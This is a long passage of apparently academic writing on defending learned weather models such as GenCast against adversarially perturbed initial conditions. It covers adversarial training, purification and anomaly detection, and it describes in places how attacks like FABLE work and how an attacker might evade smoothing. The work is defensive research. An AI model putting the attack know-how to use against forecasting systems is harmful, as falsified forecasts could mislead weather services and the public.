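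Diffusion models need even more computation, since GenCast runs about 40 denoising passes for each forecast step. Its developers avoid most of this computation in training by teaching it one denoising pass at a time, at a randomly chosen noise level. The same shortcut weakens an attack. When Imgrund and colleagues built their attack on a single noise level, its effect fell to 59% of the full attack's for wind and 34% for rain. Their full attack uses two noise levels per forecast step, four forecast steps and 50 search steps, so one perturbation takes 400 forward and 400 backward passes, compared with one of each for an ordinary GenCast training example.

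Ueyama and colleagues ran a shorter version of this attack, over one forecast step, with 100 forward and 100 backward passes. It took 14.1 seconds per case on a one-degree grid. Forty years of twelve-hourly analyses make about 29,000 cases, so attacking each case once would take nearly five days at that speed, and training normally goes through the data many times.

Imgrund and colleagues expect adversarial training to be prohibitively expensive or to make learned models worse relative to traditional forecasting systems, but they did not test this and leave the question to meteorologists. They may overestimate the expense. A developer could start from a finished model and use adversarial examples only in the last 5% of training steps. With ten search steps, this would add about 50% to the total training compute, which is substantial but hardly prohibitive for a large laboratory. It is unknown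 whether such brief adversarial training would make the model much more robust. Shorter searches would take less compute, but image classifiers trained against one-step searches sometimes learn to resist only those, and longer searches still fool them.

### The target problem

More computing power would not remove the other difficulty, which concerns the target *y*.

An image keeps its label when someone slightly alters its pixels, but the atmosphere would evolve differently from a slightly different initial state. If *M* is the evolution of the real atmosphere, the right target for a perturbed state *x* + *δ* is *M*(*x* + *δ*), but adversarial training keeps the original target, *M*(*x*). For small perturbations the two differ by about *J_g δ*, where *J_g* is again the atmosphere's real sensitivity, so adversarial training penalises the model for a response that the atmosphere actually has.

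The old target is correct, however, when an attacker has tampered with the analysis, because the atmosphere itself is still in state *x* and a good forecast should show *M*(*x*). The same five million numbers could also be a genuine analysis of an atmosphere in state *x* + *δ*, and a model that receives only the numbers cannot distinguish the two cases. Its best forecast is a compromise, weighted by how often each case occurs. No one has yet found a tampered analysis in operational use, but adversarial training weights the compromise as though an attacker had tampered with every analysis in the most harmful way possible.

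A model that produces an ensemble could, at least in principle, handle a doubtful input better by widening the spread and leaving the centre of the forecast unchanged. The drawback would then be forecasts that are less confident than they need to be. Mahendran and colleagues expect this kind of training to reduce both confidence and accuracy, but they have not measured either effect.

### A worked example

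A model with one input and one output gives a feel for the size of the effect. Suppose that tomorrow's departure from normal, *y*, is twice today's, *x*, plus an unpredictable part *n*:

$$y = 2x + n$$

The variables *x* and *n* are independent and standard normal. The factor of 2 represents the atmosphere's tendency to amplify small differences. The model forecasts *wx*, and ordinary training on enough data gives *w* = 2.

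Now let an attacker shift *x* by up to *ε*. The worst shift always pushes the forecast further from the target, so an error of size |*r*| becomes |*r*| + *ε*|*w*|. Since *r* = (2 − *w*)*x* + *n* is normal with variance *s*² = (2 − *w*)² + 1, its average size is *s*√(2/π), and the average worst-case squared error is

$$s^2 + 2\varepsilon |w|\, s\sqrt{2/\pi} + \varepsilon^2 w^2$$

For *ε* = 0.1 this is smallest at *w* ≈ 1.914. Random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 has no middle term, and the minimum is at *w* = 2/1.01 ≈ 1.980. A weather model runs on its own output, so the shortfall compounds:

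| Training | Learned growth factor | Growth of a small difference over ten steps | Share of the true growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2 | 1,024-fold | 100% |
| Random noise of 0.1 | 1.980 | 927-fold | 90.5% |
| Worst case, budget 0.1 | 1.914 | 659-fold | 64.4% |

Most of the gap comes from the middle term, which shrinks in proportion to *ε*, whereas the penalty from random noise shrinks in proportion to *ε*². With both perturbations cut to 0.01, the loss over ten steps falls to 0.1% for random noise but is still 4% for worst-case training.

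The middle term also contains *s*, the typical forecast error, so the result is less general than the table suggests. If the unpredictable part *n* is ten times smaller, worst-case training with a budget of 0.1 lowers the factor only to about 1.989. That preserves 95% of the growth over ten steps, more than with random noise. If *n* is zero, the factor stays at exactly 2, because a lower factor would create errors that the attacker could enlarge. In this simple model, worst-case training does the most damage where the outcome is hardest to predict. For real weather, that would suggest more damage to forecasts of thunderstorms and heavy rain than to those of large pressure systems, though nobody has measured it.

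The gap between chosen and random perturbations is far wider with millions of inputs than with one, and a developer who sets the budget per value would give up correspondingly more growth.

### Which sensitivities are false

Mahendran and colleagues recommend adding adversarial perturbations to the training data only to target specific weaknesses of the model, where a small change produces a very different forecast but should not. They also see some use in training on states close to the line between an extreme event and a near miss. This might help the model distinguish the two, but it could worsen forecasts in other situations and would certainly take a lot of computing. They note that such selective training is no longer adversarial training in the usual sense, and they describe the trade-off between security and skill as an open question that may have no solution. Their advice rests on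 argument alone and seems right, but a developer who follows it has to know which of the model's sensitivities the atmosphere shares.

Learned models often respond too weakly to very small perturbations. In physics-based simulations, tiny errors grow very quickly in thunderstorms, then spread to larger scales until, after about two weeks, they affect weather patterns across the planet. Meteorologists call this the butterfly effect. In *Can Artificial Intelligence-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, Selz and Craig (2023) found that small errors grew far too slowly in Pangu-Weather's forecasts to reproduce it.

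Selz and Craig repeated the test on six learned models in *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?* (2026). They shrank ECMWF's estimates of analysis error to a thousandth, added them to the analysis of 26 June 2021 and compared five forecasts from each model. In the most detailed physics-based simulation, with grid points 2.5 km apart, the variance between the forecast winds grew about 100,000-fold within twelve hours. Pangu-Weather and Aurora showed no such rapid growth. GraphCast, FourCastNetv2, GenCast and the hybrid model NeuralGCM showed some, but it was numerical noise, spread evenly over the globe and unconnected to rainfall. For FourCastNetv2 and NeuralGCM, it disappeared when Selz and Craig ran the models on CPUs instead of GPUs.

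After about two days, all the models amplified differences at roughly the right rate, with the variance doubling about once a day. Learned models therefore handle errors of the size forecasters usually deal with. Selz and Craig put the lower limit for such errors at about 10% of today's analysis uncertainty, below which the burst of growth from small scales dominates. The GenCast attack falls below that limit whether its perturbation is taken as 0.25% or 7% of the background error, so it is in the range where a learned model's response to an ordinary small disturbance is least like the atmosphere's.

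Two later studies complicate this. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues, 2026) examined four models that create an ensemble from internal randomness, starting 50 members of each on the same June day. At scales of 4,000 km and more, the spread grew realistically. At about 400 km, the ensemble version of NeuralGCM began with less than a tenth of the variance in ECMWF's physics-based ensemble and never matched it. But GenCast, FourCastNet 3 and AIFS-ENS began near the maximum variance at that scale, so the experiment shows little about how they would amplify a smaller difference. It also covers only one starting date.

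*Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) questions whether the missing error growth is a fault. Hassanzadeh and colleagues attribute it to coarse training data, which leave out small and fast processes, while Selz and Craig attribute it to errors in the analyses used for training. Hassanzadeh and colleagues found the same behaviour in models trained on simulations without data assimilation. Their clearest experiment uses the Lorenz 96 system, which couples 8 slow variables to 256 fast ones. Networks trained on all the variables at short time steps learned butterfly-like error growth. Networks of the same design trained only on the slow variables at longer steps underestimated the growth rate of errors about eightfold, but their forecasts of those variables were about seven times as accurate.

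They found a similar pattern in Pangu-Weather, which consists of four networks with time steps of 24, 6, 3 and 1 hours. The one-hour network amplified tiny errors much as a physics-based model does, but its forecasts remained useful for only 2.0 days, compared with 9.3 days for the 24-hour network. Part of that drop may instead come from running the one-hour network 24 times as often, which gives its own errors more chances to build up. The one-hour network also produced fine detail that the training data barely contain.

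If Hassanzadeh and colleagues are right, a model can forecast better by responding less than the atmosphere does, and the target problem looks milder. This is only limited help for adversarial training. Coarse data remove error growth from processes too small to forecast anyway, but a worst-case search finds whatever changes the forecast most, including the large-scale growth on which a three-day storm forecast depends. Selz and Craig also name situations in which growth from small scales may matter in practice, such as severe thunderstorms over North America and tropical cyclones that turn into mid-latitude storms, and a weather service would not want to lose more sensitivity on those days.

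Attacks seem to show the opposite fault, since a perturbation too small to notice can make GenCast forecast a hurricane-force wind. The size of the effect does not prove that the real atmosphere would never respond this way, because millions of tiny changes can add up at one place. Better evidence comes from a weather-control study by Ueyama and colleagues, who wanted to know which small interventions might weaken a rainstorm. For comparison, they ran the GenCast attack on 219 extreme-rain events from 2022, letting it change only temperature and wind, and only in the later of the two input states. They took their budget of 0.07 in normalised units from the original code, which supports the 7% reading.

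On average, the attack removed 95% of the forecast rain in the target areas, but several of its features looked unphysical. In some cases, the rain vanished without any increase nearby. The perturbations were largest high in the atmosphere, although heavy rain depends mainly on conditions at low and middle levels. When Ueyama and colleagues fed the same perturbations to GraphCast, the forecast rain decreased in examples from India and Brazil but did not decrease enough in one from Japan.

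This suggests that the attack relies at least partly on quirks of GenCast, the kind of weakness that Mahendran and colleagues' adversarial training is meant to remove. The partial success against GraphCast may reflect real physics, or the two models may share some quirks because they come from the same laboratory and were trained on the same archive. Ueyama and colleagues did not run a physics-based model from the perturbed analysis, which would have helped to show which explanation is right.

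### Corrected targets from a physics-based model

Such a run could also repair the training target. The developer would run a physics-based model *P* twice, from the original analysis and from the perturbed one, and add the difference to the old target:

$$y' = y + P(x+\delta) - P(x)$$

Taking the difference cancels many of the physics-based model's own errors. If *P* responds to the perturbation as strongly as the learned model does, the target shifts with the forecast and training does not reduce that sensitivity. If *P* hardly responds, the target stays near *y* and training suppresses the learned model's response. Training would then remove only false sensitivities, as recommended, without anyone having to sort them by hand.

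Recomputing the true answer after a perturbation has a precedent, though only in testing. In *Is AI Robust Enough for Scientific Research?*, Zhang, Song and colleagues (2024) attacked a network that predicts the energy of a methane molecule and the forces on its atoms. Moving the atoms changes the true answer, so they ran a quantum-mechanical simulation on the altered positions and measured the network's error against the new result. The network still did badly, especially when the displacements followed its gradient. In another test, on the airflow around a wing, they perturbed only the points at which the network calculates the pressure. They left the wing's shape and the flow conditions unchanged because a small change there could alter the real flow. A weather developer could borrow this second idea too, by training only on changes that the atmosphere would quickly smooth out.

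For weather, this takes considerable computation because every new perturbation needs a new physics-based run. Ten passes through 29,000 analyses, with a twelve-hour run for each, come to about 400 years of simulated weather. A coarse model could do these runs, but it is least reliable for the small-scale growth in dispute. The search should also change, because the most harmful perturbation is now the one for which the learned and physics-based forecasts differ most. Finding it properly would require the gradients of both models. Searching with the learned model alone and running the physics-based model once at the end would take less computation.

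Physics-based models also need initial winds, pressures and temperatures that are in balance with one another. Ueyama and colleagues warn that a perturbation which ignores this balance may decay in the first hours of a run. That decay might be the right training target if the real atmosphere would damp the disturbance too. But it could equally be an artefact of how the physics-based model starts up, in which case the learned model would learn to ignore a disturbance that would have real effects.

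Selz and Craig discuss a related proposal to train a learned ensemble model on physics-based forecasts started from tiny perturbations. Sidik's *Eos* article, *AI Meets Its Match*, likewise mentions generating artificial data to teach models how errors grow. Selz and Craig expect such a model to work only for the perturbation size in its training data and to be of little use for everyday forecasting. Their more basic objection to training on long simulations is that the learned model would imitate another model instead of the atmosphere. The same objection applies to corrected targets. Learned models have overtaken physics-based ones on most measures by learning from analyses, and a developer who trained on model output instead would lose some of that advantage.

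### Evidence from tests

The most relevant experiment tests an attack but no defence. For ten starting dates in 2018, Zhang and colleagues perturbed FourCastNet's inputs by 0.05 in the model's rescaled units, using the gradient to choose the sign of each change, and compared this with changes of the same size with random signs. The chosen signs produced spurious wind patterns and clearly larger errors, while the forecasts under random signs looked much like the unperturbed ones. Because only the direction of the change differs, this comparison has the control that Arif and colleagues' lacked. It is also a harsher test than a real attack, since they perturbed the model's output again at every forecast step, while an attacker could change only the analysis.

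The result confirms that a one-step search, which takes the least computation of any search, reveals perturbation directions in FourCastNet that random noise does not. A developer could therefore generate adversarial examples for this model with about twice the compute of normal training. The result does not show that training on them would help.

Zhang and colleagues instead suggest leaving part of a network's weights at their random starting values so that its response stays smoother. They tested this on the two-dimensional Poisson equation, a standard physics problem. Under a perturbation of 0.3, the error of the partly trained network rose by 38%, and that of an ordinary network by 406%. At the smallest perturbation, 0.01, the ordinary network did slightly better. These figures are relative to each network's own error without an attack, so they don't show which network was more accurate.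 The test problem is also much simpler than the atmosphere.

The closest test of adversarial training comes from wind power. In *Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Wind Power Forecasts*, Heinrich, Scholz and colleagues (2024) attacked one network that predicts the output of individual wind farms and another that predicts output for all of Germany. The network for Germany was much more vulnerable, and adversarial training made it considerably more robust. Their attacker falsifies the weather forecast that the power model takes as input, which is easier to defend against than an attack on a weather model's initial conditions. A false forecast does not change the wind, and a turbine does not amplify small differences from one day to the next as the atmosphere does. The network also runs only once per forecast, so a small loss of sensitivity cannot compound.

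Liu and colleagues carried out adversarial training in their electricity experiments with a second network, which learned to produce harmful perturbations while the forecasting network learned to withstand them. Adversarial training generally held up better than smoothing against attacks on many series, but ten series are a tiny system compared with a global grid, and electricity demand in one place does not grow out of small disturbances in another, as weather can. Both tests show that worst-case training can work in forecasting when the original target stays valid, a condition that weather does not meet.

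A defence can be useful without stopping every attack. Imgrund and colleagues recommend that developers routinely test new weather models against attacks like theirs and give robustness more weight alongside accuracy. They acknowledge that this may not remove the threat but say it could force an attacker to add more noise, which would weaken the attack or make it easier to detect. They are discussing how to test and choose models, but the same reasoning would apply to a model made partly robust by adversarial training.

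By their own figures, if the noise budget is read literally, a model would have to withstand perturbations about three times as strong as now for wind, and more than five times as strong for rain, before the attacker reached the assumed cap. Ueyama and colleagues' value of 0.07 supports a different reading, in which perturbation strength grows with the square root of the noise increase. Factors of about 1.8 for wind and at least 2.2 for rain would then be enough.

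## Cleaning the analysis before the forecast

Projection is meant to remove a perturbation by replacing the analysis with a similar state that is typical of past weather. Researchers in image recognition call this purification and have tested it many times. No one seems to have published a test on a learned weather model, so the support for it comes from tests with other kinds of data, the measured accuracy of programs that compress weather data, and calculation.

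### Why real weather fills a small part of the grid

An analysis is a grid of five million numbers, and almost all possible grids of that size would look like television static. In real weather, neighbouring points have similar temperatures. Away from the equator, the wind blows roughly along lines of equal pressure, and faster where the lines are closer together. Because of such constraints, far fewer numbers are enough to approximate a real state.

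*LatENSO v1.0* (2026) describes thirteen fields over the tropical Pacific with 32 numbers, from which a neural network rebuilds 79% of the variance in departures from normal. A simpler linear method needs 89 numbers to do as well. Both figures are somewhat optimistic because they come from the same record that was used for fitting. Daily global weather is also harder to compress than slow seasonal changes in one ocean.

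A perturbation computed from a model's gradients need not satisfy these constraints. A cleaning step is meant to remove the part that violates them.

### Three ways to clean an analysis

**Principal components** are the patterns that account for most of the variation in past analyses. The defender keeps the leading *k* patterns, stored as the columns of a matrix *U_k*, and discards everything else:

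$$P(x) = \bar{x} + U_k U_k^{\top}(x - \bar{x})$$

The calculation subtracts the long-term average *x̄*, measures how strongly each pattern is present, and rebuilds the state from those *k* measurements. It is linear, so a perturbation *δ* always becomes *U_k U_k*ᵀ*δ*, whatever the weather state. If *δ* were spread evenly over all directions, keeping 1,000 patterns out of five million dimensions would leave √(1,000/5,000,000), or 1.4%, of its length. Much more of a deliberately chosen perturbation may remain, since the leading patterns include the large-scale features that steer a forecast.

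**An autoencoder** is a pair of neural networks. The encoder *E* compresses the state into a short list of numbers, called the latent state, and the decoder *D* rebuilds the full grid from it. Training minimises the difference between the original and the copy:

$$P(x) = D(E(x)), \qquad \min_{E,D}\; \mathbb{E}\,\|x - D(E(x))\|^2$$

Autoencoders can learn how weather variables depend on one another. In *Physically Consistent Global Atmospheric Data Assimilation with Machine Learning in Latent Space*, Fan, Fei and colleagues (2025) compressed 69 global variables 16-fold and carried out data assimilation on the latent state. When they supplied a single made-up reading that raised the height of a pressure surface, the decoded winds formed an anticyclone around it, rotating in the direction physics requires for each hemisphere.

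But an autoencoder is a neural network, so a small, deliberately chosen change to its input might change its output a lot. Fan and colleagues found that their decoder responds almost proportionally to changes of the size that assimilation makes. They tested it with differences between real states, so their result is only weak evidence of how it would respond to perturbations chosen to exploit it.

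**Diffusion purification** adds random noise to the suspect analysis and then removes it with a model trained on past analyses. *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (2022) introduced this method, DiffPure, for images. With noise *n* of strength *σ*, the two stages are

$$x_\sigma = x + \delta + \sigma n, \qquad P(x+\delta) \approx x_\sigma + \sigma^2\, \nabla \log p_\sigma(x_\sigma)$$

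Here *p_σ* is the probability of a noisy state given the training data, and its gradient points towards more likely states. A network trained to remove noise learns this gradient. The formula gives, in one step, the average of all clean states that could have produced *x_σ*. DiffPure instead takes many small steps and produces a single sharp state, whereas the average would be blurred.

In *Appa*, Andry, Rozet and colleagues (2025) trained a diffusion model on the ERA5 archive for data assimilation, and it is also suitable for cleaning. It works on an autoencoder's latent states, so this use would combine the second and third methods. It also handles 25 hourly states together, so a perturbation would have to look plausible over time as well as on a single map.

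The noise level is hard to choose because too little noise leaves the perturbation in place and too much destroys the content (*Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, 2023). Strong noise can also make an image drift towards the wrong kind of object (*TARO*, 2026), and the equivalent in weather would be a realistic storm in the wrong place.

A simple case shows what the noise removes. If past weather followed a normal distribution, the formula above would multiply each pattern's departure from average by

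$$\frac{\lambda}{\lambda + \sigma^2}$$

where *λ* is the variance of past analyses along that pattern. Take noise of 1 °C at every grid point. A broad pattern over 10,000 points, with typical departures of only 0.1 °C at each, has *λ* = 10,000 × 0.1² = 100, and 99% of it survives. The same departure at one isolated point has *λ* = 0.01, and 1% survives. So the cleaner selects by pattern. Any part of a perturbation that follows a common, broad pattern passes almost untouched, however weak it is.

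### When cleaning helps

The forecast from a cleaned, manipulated analysis differs from the forecast without any attack for two reasons:

$$F(P(x+\delta)) - F(x) = \underbrace{F(P(x)) - F(x)}_{\text{effect of cleaning}} + \underbrace{F(P(x+\delta)) - F(P(x))}_{\text{what is left of the attack}}$$

Cleaning helps if this total is smaller than the attack's effect without cleaning, *F*(*x* + *δ*) − *F*(*x*). It must reduce the attack's effect by more than the error it adds by removing useful signal. On days without an attack, which may be every day, only the first term, the error from lost signal, remains.

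Both terms are differences between forecasts, so comparing the sizes of changes to the analysis can make an autoencoder look worse or better than it is. An autoencoder whose errors are much larger than the perturbation may still help, because its errors do not all push the forecast towards the attacker's target. Large errors also do not prove that the autoencoder has removed the perturbation. It can reconstruct two analyses that differ by 0.07 °C with an error of 2 °C in each, and the reconstructions can still differ by 0.07 °C.

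### Reconstruction errors and attack sizes

The sizes are still worth comparing, with those cautions. Appa's autoencoder compresses the atmosphere 450-fold. When Andry and colleagues measured its error separately for each variable and height, about half of the values were below 0.10 standard deviations. For converting temperature errors to degrees, one standard deviation of near-surface temperature is 21 °C in the ERA5 data on which Deng, Galib and colleagues (2025) tested a different attack in *FABLE*.

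| Change to near-surface temperature | Typical size |
|---|---|
| Reconstruction error of 0.10 standard deviations | 2.1 °C |
| Background error (round figure for illustration) | 1 °C |
| Average change made by FABLE | 0.18 °C |
| GenCast attack at 7% of background error | 0.07 °C |
| GenCast attack at 0.25% of background error | 0.0025 °C |

Temperature is among the variables Appa reconstructs best, so the actual temperature error is probably below 2.1 °C. The analysis error should also be smaller than the background error, since assimilation is meant to reduce it. Even so, this autoencoder could easily add more error than the analysis already contains, to remove a perturbation perhaps 30 to 800 times smaller.

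Fan and colleagues report more encouraging results. They compared their latent-space analyses with weather-balloon and surface readings they had held back. On average, the errors exceeded ERA5's by only 0.09 °C for temperature and the equivalent of about 1.7 m for the height of pressure surfaces. They used a few thousand observations every twelve hours, far fewer than ERA5 uses. The comparison also favored ERA5 because it had already assimilated the held-back readings.

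The 0.09 °C understates how far the two analyses differ, because independent errors combine as the square root of the sum of their squares. If ERA5's error against these readings were 1 °C, an extra independent error of 0.43 °C would raise the total to only 1.09 °C. An error of 0.43 °C is still well below 2 °C, though several times the size of the GenCast perturbation.

A developer can reduce an autoencoder's reconstruction error by compressing less, but then more of the perturbation is likely to survive. *Benchmarking Generative Models for Near-Surface Data Assimilation on Real Station Observations* (2026) reports average errors for near-surface weather, in normalised units, of 0.01 with almost no compression, 0.12 at about 4-fold compression and 0.25 at about 15-fold.

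The effect on forecasts is less clear. In Fan and colleagues' simulated experiments, forecasts from latent-space analyses showed no sudden growth of error, which suggests that the weather model could tolerate the lost detail. With real observations, forecasts of some variables started out accurate but deteriorated within the first few steps. Fan and colleagues suspect a mismatch between their analyses and the ERA5 data used to train the weather model. Cleaned analyses could cause the same problem, although a developer could fine-tune the model on them.

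*Demystifying Data-Driven Probabilistic Medium-Range Weather Forecasting* (2026) describes a harsher test that ran the whole forecast in an autoencoder's latent space. The forecasts were competitive at 6 and 12 hours but fell behind ECMWF's physics-based ensemble at longer lead times. Of the two versions tried, the one with the lower reconstruction error accumulated forecast errors faster. A defender should therefore choose a cleaning step by its effect on forecasts. Reconstruction error may be more useful as an alarm, since an unusually high error may mean the analysis needs checking.

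### Fine detail and record-breaking extremes

A cleaning step mostly discards small-scale detail. In Appa's reconstructions, the energy at large and medium scales matches the original very well, with a slight discrepancy at the smallest scales. *End-to-end data-driven prediction of urban airflow and pollutant dispersion* (2026) describes its autoencoder as a low-pass filter, which keeps broad features and removes rapid variations.

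Small scales contain little of the atmosphere's energy, but thunderstorms begin there. Losing small-scale detail may harm a learned model less than a physics-based one, because several learned models hardly respond to tiny disturbances. The loss is also greater for some variables than for others. LatENSO's 32 latent numbers recover only 38% of the variance in the heat that passes directly between sea and air, while 32 linear patterns recover 53%.

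Evidence is mixed on whether compression preserves extremes. *Neural Compression of Atmospheric States* (2024) found that its compressed copies kept the eye of Hurricane Matthew and temperatures of about 45 °C in the Indian heatwave of 2015. Its model tended to overestimate high temperatures and winds rather than flatten them. *Compressing multidimensional weather and climate data into neural networks* (2022) fitted a network to a single data set. The network smoothed out fine detail, and its errors at the centre of a hurricane were among the largest anywhere. A conventional compression program preserved the centre better but was less accurate elsewhere.

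A record-breaking event is harder still, because past analyses contain nothing quite like it. Principal components can scale up a familiar pattern without limit, but Appa's encoder passes its output through the function *z*/√(1 + *z*²/25), which keeps every latent number between −5 and 5, so it may turn an unprecedented state into a more ordinary one. A diffusion model would tend to pull the state towards states that were more common in its training data. The forecast would then start from a weakened version of the event, on a day when accuracy matters more than usual.

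### What smoothing might remove from FABLE

FABLE is a useful test case because it deliberately puts larger changes into fine detail. It uses the Haar wavelet transform, which splits two neighbouring values *a* and *b* into a shared part and a difference:

$$C^{L} = \frac{a+b}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad C^{H} = \frac{a-b}{\sqrt{2}}$$

Raising *a* by 0.1 °C and lowering *b* by the same amount changes only *C^H*. Applying the transform along time, longitude and latitude gives eight bands, from smooth in all three directions to rapidly varying in all three. Deng and colleagues search for changes to these bands that produce the desired forecast, penalizing larger changes more. The penalty weight is 0.8 for bands that vary rapidly in one direction, 0.5 for two and 0.2 for three.

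They tested this on a version of FourCastNet retrained to predict one variable on a very coarse grid, with points 5.6 degrees apart. They aimed to shift the forecast temperature around a chosen place by 9 to 10 °C. The average change to the input was 0.0087 standard deviations, or 0.18 °C, less than half that of any other attack they tried. But the limit on the change at any single point was loose, at 2.5 standard deviations, or over 50 °C.

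Whether smoothing would defeat FABLE depends on whether the attack changes the smoothest of its eight bands, which is unclear. According to the paper's discussion of running time, FABLE does not perturb that band, but the published algorithm updates all eight. If the band stays fixed, the changes cancel within every block of two rows, two columns and two time steps, so replacing each block by its average would remove the attack completely. On this grid, a block is about 1,250 km wide at the equator and spans two six-hour steps, so the averaging would also erase a hurricane. Gentler smoothing would preserve more of the weather but also more of the attack. If the smoothest band changes too, part of the attack would remain even after block averaging.

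Deng and colleagues tested only anomaly detectors as a defence, not smoothing or any other cleaning step, but their experiments suggest how an attacker might respond to smoothing. When they shifted the penalties to favour smoother changes, the forecasts came closer to the attacker's target, although the changes became larger and less natural. Fine detail helps hide FABLE's changes but seems to make the target harder to reach, so an attacker who expects smoothing could use broader patterns. The attacker could also include the cleaning step in the gradient calculation and search for perturbations that survive it.

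### Perturbations that look like weather

A cleaning step cannot remove a perturbation that turns one plausible state into another. Ueyama and colleagues' weather-control study shows that such changes can have large effects. Their method nudges the state towards less rain in the target area at each step of GenCast's denoising process, and the remaining steps keep the result close to realistic weather.

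This cut the forecast rain by 31% to 85%, depending on the strength of the nudges, compared with 95% for the attack. The changes were smaller overall than the attack's, varied smoothly and were largest at low and middle levels, where heavy rain forms. Some of the missing rain reappeared nearby, as one would expect physically. The changes also carried over to GraphCast better than the attack did.

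Ueyama and colleagues wanted realistic interventions and did not try to clean the altered states. But they made the changes with a diffusion model, and a second diffusion model trained on the same archive should remove little of them. They altered the state only twelve hours before the rain, so the experiment doesn't show how well weather-like changes work over two or three days.

The study also found that, under the ordinary attack, GenCast's internal representation drifted away from that of the real weather in the later denoising steps. This may mean that the attack moves the analysis outside the range of natural states, which a cleaner could exploit. But the drift was measured while GenCast was producing the forecast, so it may only reflect that this attack changed the forecast more.

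### Tests of purification in other fields

In its original tests on images, DiffPure was more accurate than earlier purification methods under an attack designed for such defences, by 11 percentage points on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, and by 16 points on pictures of faces. *Defending Against Frequency-Based Attacks with Diffusion Models* (2025) uses the same two steps against image attacks that alter chosen frequencies, which is the closest parallel to cleaning a FABLE perturbation.

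Outside images, *Diffusion-based Adversarial Purification for Intrusion Detection* (2024) cleans network traffic records before a classifier checks them for intrusions. It aims to add just enough noise to hide the perturbation while preserving the structure the classifier needs. The nearest test with physical time series comes from power grids. *INTARG* (2026) describes earlier work that used diffusion purification when classifying power-system events under real-time constraints, and notes that such defences often trade robustness against accuracy and computation.

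All of these systems sort inputs into categories, and an input's category usually stays the same when some detail is lost. Losing the same detail may change a weather forecast, so success in classification is weak evidence that purification would work for weather.

A first test on a weather model would not be especially difficult. The code for the GenCast attack is public, and Appa's autoencoder took two days to train on 64 GPUs. A researcher could clean both attacked and untouched analyses, run GenCast on each, and measure the two terms in the equation above.

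### Data assimilation as a filter

Weather services already run a cleaning step of a kind. In its standard form, data assimilation looks for the state *x* that minimises

$$J(x) = \tfrac{1}{2}(x-x_b)^{\top}B^{-1}(x-x_b) + \tfrac{1}{2}(y-H(x))^{\top}R^{-1}(y-H(x))$$

The first term penalises distance from the short earlier forecast *x_b*, and the second penalises disagreement with the observations *y*. *H* converts a state into the readings that instruments would give. *B* and *R* describe the expected errors of the forecast and the observations. For one temperature and one thermometer, with expected errors *b* and *r*, the solution is

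$$x_a = x_b + \frac{b^2}{b^2+r^2}\,(y - x_b)$$

If *b* is 1 °C and *r* is 2 °C, the reading gets a weight of one fifth, so an attacker has to falsify it by 0.35 °C to move the analysis by 0.07 °C. Larger falsifications may fail quality control. Fan and colleagues, for example, rejected readings that differed from both ERA5 and the short forecast by more than twice the typical error of a 48-hour forecast.

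The weight has the same form as the factor in the diffusion example, but assimilation uses a much more precise estimate of the expected weather. It compares the readings with a forecast for that particular hour, which may be wrong by 1 °C, whereas a diffusion model of past weather relies on the range of states that have occurred, which may span tens of degrees. A perturbation that survives assimilation is therefore likely to survive diffusion too.

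Assimilation also spreads a single false reading that it accepts into a smooth, balanced pattern, like the anticyclone in the experiment by Fan and colleagues. This happens because *B* describes how errors at different places and in different variables are correlated. A cleaning step is designed to preserve balanced patterns of this kind.

The published attacks on GenCast, FourCastNet and GraphCast change the finished analysis, so they bypass data assimilation. Cleaning is therefore most likely to work against an attacker who can edit the analysis file, for example after breaking into a forecasting centre's computers. But a digital signature added when the analysis is made would expose any later edit without reducing forecast skill. A signature doesn't help against an attacker who falsifies observations, and cleaning probably removes less of that manipulation than experiments on finished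 analyses suggest. A fair test would pass falsified observations through a real assimilation system, then clean the resulting analysis.

### Forecasting from raw observations

Some new models do not use an analysis. ECMWF's *From observations to forecasts* (3 November 2026) describes a prototype called AI-DOP that runs every day in real time. It takes in the latest 30 hours of observations in six-hour windows, builds an internal state from them, and forecasts from that state. Its inputs include satellite soundings and data from surface stations, ships, buoys, balloons and aircraft, but so far it uses only a limited part of the available observations.

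AI-DOP has no analysis to clean, and it does not explicitly weigh each reading against a physics-based forecast. It may learn to make a similar comparison as it moves through the five windows, since its training data contain ordinary instrument errors, but nobody has shown that this would also work for deliberate errors. The observations go through the same initial processing as those for ECMWF's conventional assimilation, but the AI-DOP team lists real-time quality control among the remaining challenges.

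A defender could still project the observations themselves, but the cleaner would have to learn what plausible sets of readings look like, including gaps, delays and instruments that are only sometimes available. The defender could also clean AI-DOP's internal state, which would be similar to cleaning an autoencoder's latent state.

WeatherNext 3, which Google runs operationally, combines both kinds of input. It takes two analyses six hours apart and the twelve most recent hourly images from geostationary satellites (Rasp, Babenko and colleagues, *WeatherNext 3*, 2026). The newest image is at least five hours more recent than the latest analysis, and the hourly images let the model produce a new forecast every hour. Cleaning only the analysis would leave these images untouched, so an attacker who controlled a geostationary satellite could reach the model without going through assimilation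 or projection. The newest images improve short-range forecasts most for fast-changing weather such as rain, and smoothing them heavily would lose some of that benefit.

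## Detecting manipulated inputs

An anomaly detector reduces forecast accuracy only if someone acts on a false alarm. Weather services already run simple detectors on the observations they receive. Two studies have assessed statistical detectors against attacks on learned weather models, one by calculation under ideal conditions and the other with a working detector. Both detectors missed most of the stealthiest attacks at first, but the results leave considerable room for better detectors.

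### What quality control catches

Before assimilation, ECMWF compares most readings with the short earlier forecast. According to ECMWF's *IFS Documentation* (2026), which describes the system in use since 12 May 2026, a reading *y* counts as incorrect when

$$\left(y - H(x_b)\right)^2 > k\,(\sigma_o^2 + \sigma_b^2)$$

Here *H*(*x_b*) is the reading that the short forecast implies, and *σ_o* and *σ_b* are the expected errors of the observation and the forecast. The factor *k* is 25 for wind, temperature and humidity, so ECMWF normally rejects a temperature only if it is more than five standard deviations from the expected value. For surface pressure and the height of pressure surfaces, *k* is 36, so the limit is six standard deviations. ECMWF gives smaller departures a warning flag, starting at three standard deviations for temperature. If four consecutive layers of a weather-balloon profile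 are flagged this way, ECMWF drops all four.

ECMWF removes duplicate reports, thins dense satellite data, and keeps a monthly blocklist of stations that have recently been too noisy or biased. It also gives outliers less weight during assimilation. The Joint Center for Satellite Data Assimilation (JCSDA), a partnership of US agencies, provides software with similar checks. An example in JCSDA's *Generic QC Filters* keeps a suspicious wind reading but doubles its expected error, which reduces its influence on the analysis.

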